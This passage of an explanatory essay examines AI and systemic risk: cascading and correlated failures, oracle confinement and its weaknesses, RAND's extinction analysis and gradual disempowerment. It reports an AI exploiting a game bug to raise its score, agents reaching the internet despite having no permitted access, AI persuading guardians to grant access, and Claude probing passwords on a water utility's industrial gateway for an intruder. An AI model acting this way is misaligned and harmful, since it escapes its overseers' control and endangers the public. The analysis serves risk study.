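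Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If further failures happen independently and at random, about 41% of cascades with r = 0.9 stop at the first failure, while nearly 2% include 100 or more failures. An operator who has seen twenty small incidents may believe that the system contains its failures well, even though a very large one is still possible.

Roughly, r is the number of connections a component has, multiplied by the chance that a failure passes along each of them. With 18 connections and a 5% chance, r is 0.9. Removing eight of those connections lowers r to 0.5 and the expected number of failures from 10 to 2. Removing five more lowers r to 0.25, but the expected number falls only to 1.3, so most of the benefit comes from the early cuts.

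But connections also help a system survive. Williams and Yampolskiy note that sparse connections limit how far a component's failure spreads but also make the system less robust. In an electricity grid, a region that loses a power station can draw on its neighbours, but the same lines can spread an overload. In August 2003 several lines in Ohio failed after touching overgrown trees. Their load moved to other lines, which then failed too, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The joint task force that investigated found that a software fault had silenced the alarms in the Ohio control room, so the operators did not know they needed to act.

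### When many sites fail together

Suppose 100 plants each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. They could fail independently, or they could all run the same AI model and stop at once because of a flaw in it.

| | Plants fail independently | Plants fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than five plants | About 0.05% | 1% |
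| Chance of losing all 100 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The owner of a single plant faces the same risk in both cases, so they have no reason to prefer either. A government that could cover the loss of five plants but not 100 has a strong reason to prefer independence.

In the second case, if the model misreads an unusual combination of heat and humidity, one heatwave can stop all 100 plants, even if they have no connection to one another or to the internet. Using different models would help more than isolating the plants. If half of them used a second model with unrelated flaws, the chance of losing all 100 would fall to 0.01%, although the chance of losing at least 50 would roughly double, to 2%.

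An ordinary software update caused a failure of this kind on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its Falcon program, which runs deep inside Windows to spot attacks. According to the company's analysis, one type of rule required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules hadn't used the 21st input, but one of the new rules did, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read it.

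Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the crashed computers often could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. In some places the crashes led to further failures. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the changes.

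Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would discover any faults first. That setting applied to the program but not to its detection rules, so the bad update reached these customers at the same time as everyone else. It came through the update channel, which customers had installed to make themselves safer. CrowdStrike has since released detection rules in stages.

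AI makes such channels more important because one company's model can run in many places. A paper by RAND, an American research organisation, raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Regulators have warned about similar models in finance for the same reason. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the concern to humanity as a whole, which has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail for different reasons. If governments, companies and households all came to rely on a few models, they would lose some of that protection, even if each model were more reliable than what it replaced.

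### Can an AI harm only what people connect it to?

Williams and Yampolskiy claimed in 2021 that current AI can do harm only through the power people put directly in its control. If this is right, an AI's owner can identify what it could damage by listing what it controls, and can limit the damage by giving it control of fewer things. Their claim covered only the AI of the time, and they expected a future AI with general intelligence to be different.

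Other parts of their paper qualify it. They describe an AI that was supposed to earn points by playing a video game but found a bug that raised its score without further progress. They also point out that the virtual machines people use to confine software have security flaws. They write that researchers seldom took precautions against escape because nobody believed the AI systems of 2021 could break out of the simulations used to test them.

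Proposals for an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, go furthest in limiting connections. The oracle has no motors, accounts or network access, and a person decides what to do with each answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a related system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own.

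Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Their main reason is that the people who read an oracle's answers also connect it to the world. Readers have hands, passwords and authority over other people, so an AI that can influence them can affect whatever they control. If engineers ask an oracle to design a better reactor and the design contains a flaw they cannot recognise, they will build the flaw themselves, even though the AI has no motors or network access.

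An oracle might also persuade somebody to give it more access. This argument first rested mostly on thought experiments, but AI has since been more persuasive than skilled people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The effect mostly faded within months, which is reassuring about lasting beliefs but much less so about access, because a person can connect a cable or share a password in a minute. However, the participants had little at stake, while an oracle's guardian would have training and strict rules.

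*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two ways to limit an oracle's influence on the people who read its answers. One is to have the oracle choose from a short list of answers written by people. A choice among 1,000 answers carries about 10 bits of information, while a 300-word reply carries well over 1,000 bits, so the oracle has far less room to persuade anyone. It can still choose a harmful answer if the list contains one.

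Their other design removes the reward for influencing the reader. Suppose an oracle predicts a share's price next week. In a few randomly chosen cases, nobody sees the prediction, and a machine scores it a week later. In the rest, people read the prediction, but it isn't scored. The oracle therefore gains nothing from a prediction that makes itself come true, unlike the recommender that raised its accuracy by changing its users. The design works only for questions that a machine can score without anyone acting on the answer. It also assumes that training gives the oracle no goal other than a high score.

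A capable system may also find connections that its designers did not know about. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits acted as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The program did not understand radio or aim to escape, but because it selected circuits by their results, it used a connection that nobody had listed.

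People also add connections. An oracle becomes an agent when a user writes a short program that prompts it for the next command, runs that command and sends back the result. Many of today's agents work much like this, with a language model producing text that other software carries out. A developer who sells access to an oracle can forbid such use, but the limit then depends on customers' compliance as well as on the oracle's design.

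Barrett and colleagues describe two ways a highly capable AI might come to control critical systems such as power grids. People may put it there deliberately and later lose control of it, or it may spread into these systems by itself. A risk assessment based only on a list of approved uses would miss the second route. Engineers normally calculate a plant's risk by diagramming the sequences of events that lead to an accident and combining the known failure rates of the plant's parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an AI can create paths to failure that are missing from such diagrams. They therefore recommend rough ranges for likelihood and severity, with the assumptions written down, instead of precise probabilities.

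The incidents of 2026 show that this concern already applies to current systems. OpenAI's agents had no permitted internet access, yet they reached Hugging Face. Current agents can therefore affect things their owners never meant to connect them to. However, an AI can still affect only what it can reach through some real path, including security flaws and people who read its output. OpenAI's agents got out through a software store that was connected to the internet, whereas AISI's fully simulated tests had no such way out.

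Limiting connections can prevent a great deal of harm, but the owner has to account for every path that exists, not just the approved ones. This is much easier for a controller with one cable to one valve than for an agent on an office network. It gets harder as AI systems get better at finding security flaws, because they then have more paths through the same network.

### What extinction would require

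In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers asked whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings on each threat.

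| Threat | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | All the world's 12,000 or more warheads could not reach everyone or irradiate all usable farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves | Possible, but of unknown likelihood |
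| Very strong greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The RAND team identified four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The physical systems include the means of launching weapons and the factories that make chemicals. By this analysis, an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, so keeping AI away from those systems would be enough to prevent extinction.

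The argument is weaker, though, because the four requirements overlap. RAND notes that an AI would need either capable robots or people's help to act in the physical world. An AI that is good enough at persuasion might therefore gain control of a factory through its managers and also get people to maintain its computers. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of meeting each requirement. If the four are independent, its chance of meeting them all is 1 in 10,000. If success at persuasion always brings physical control and maintenance, only two separate requirements remain, and the chance is 1 in 100. The number of barriers matters less than whether one event can defeat several of them, as when an interlock shares a thermometer with its controller.

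The conclusion also depends on how quickly the AI acts. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the electricity and computers that an AI now depends on would almost certainly fail once enough people had died, before it could reach the survivors. One reply, on the page of Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, is that an AI with permanent control could wait until machines were able to maintain themselves. This reply assumes lasting control, which is the hardest part of the scenario to explain, but it does show that RAND's obstacles are weaker against a slow process than against a sudden attack.

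Vermeer states that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for extinction, since somebody or something would have to hunt down the last survivors, but it is little reassurance about smaller disasters. A shared flaw that shut down a continent's power stations in winter could kill very many people without anyone or anything intending it.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes: a collapse of civilisation that the survivors can never repair, and disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost all real influence over the future. They insist that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. An AI's ability to break into a network is little evidence that the damage would spread, that people would fail to stop it, or that they could not recover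 afterwards.

### How scarce is the knowledge to do damage?

An AI with access to physical equipment would still have to know how to wreck it, and few attackers do, as Help Net Security argued in its account of the Israeli cold rooms. ZionSiphon, a malicious program for attacking Israeli water plants, is another example of attackers lacking that knowledge. Its developers managed to write the part that spreads on USB sticks, but an error in its check for targets makes it delete itself. Even without that error, the function that should have raised the chlorine level and the flow only adds text to a file.

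Language models may supply some of the missing knowledge. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Claude and GPT-4.1 to steal data from Mexican government bodies, including the water utility in Monterrey. The intruder had been looking for data until Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target. When told to attack the gateway, Claude tried likely passwords, but none worked. The security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

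Help Net Security takes the case as a sign that the gap in expertise is starting to close. A single failed attack can support only part of that claim. Claude recognised an industrial gateway that the intruder had not, but this takes much less knowledge than deciding which valves to open. Scarce expertise also gives no protection against accidents or crude attacks. For example, someone set a Swedish shop's freezers to 50 degrees, which required no understanding of refrigeration.

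### Many small transfers of control

All these arguments concern an AI that gains a dangerous connection at some identifiable moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger with no such moment, in which people hand AI one task after another for good reasons and eventually find that they can no longer direct the system as a whole.

Their argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also have to take account of people because they can't run without human participation. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends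 on police who could refuse an order.

If AI did most of this work, people would lose both kinds of influence, even if no AI wanted power or disobeyed its owner. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Companies and countries would still have reasons to keep replacing people with AI, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that did not.

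Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct an unhealthy one moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. Companies can also use economic power to buy political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades, so trouble can cascade from one institution to others.

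A toy model shows where the argument can fail. In it, people start by making all important decisions, and each year they hand AI 5% of those they still make. They may also take back a share of the decisions they handed over earlier.

| Share of handed-over decisions that people take back each year | Decisions people make after 20 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 8% | 0% |
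| 1% | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

No single year looks alarming in any row. The long-run result depends on how readily people take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues in effect argue that taking decisions back gets harder as people lose money, skills and political influence. If the rate at which people do so fell from 5% towards zero, a society could start on the bottom row and end on the top one. The model counts every decision equally, so it cannot show whether the 17% that people keep in the middle row includes the decisions that matter most.

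Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating tasks to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still hold the final say, be able to replace the AI, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. This arrangement becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. Reversibility is therefore a more useful test of disempowerment than the number of tasks AI performs. A city that uses AI to plan its buses gives up little if it can return to its own planners next month, but much more if it has dismissed them and lost their records, even if the buses run just as well.

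The main objection is that societies respond as this happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as passive and include only feedback that makes matters worse, leaving out the negative feedback that counteracts it. People have often organised to resist new technology, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

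Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls the companies that develop it. If countries give up control at different speeds, the slower ones can learn from the others' mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that competition between countries works against this, because a government that sees a rival gain a military advantage from AI may feel it has to follow.

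The historical cases only partly support Jedlička. They show that people resist, but the Luddites did not stop the machines, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Employers in 1812 also still needed workers, which gave the workers some power. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim, which no past technology has tested, is that AI could remove that need. They also expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to prevent. Their own case is weak because it rests on incentives and analogies, and they do not measure how much influence people have already lost.

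Resistance can also cause harm. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption could come from conflict between people who depend on AI for their income and people who have lost their income to it, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. Negative feedback also has to arrive in time, as in the example of the tank with the delayed thermometer, and political feedback is slow. For example, the EU AI Act's duties for critical infrastructure will take effect more than three years after the law itself, so operators have that long to build their plants and staffing around the systems the law covers.
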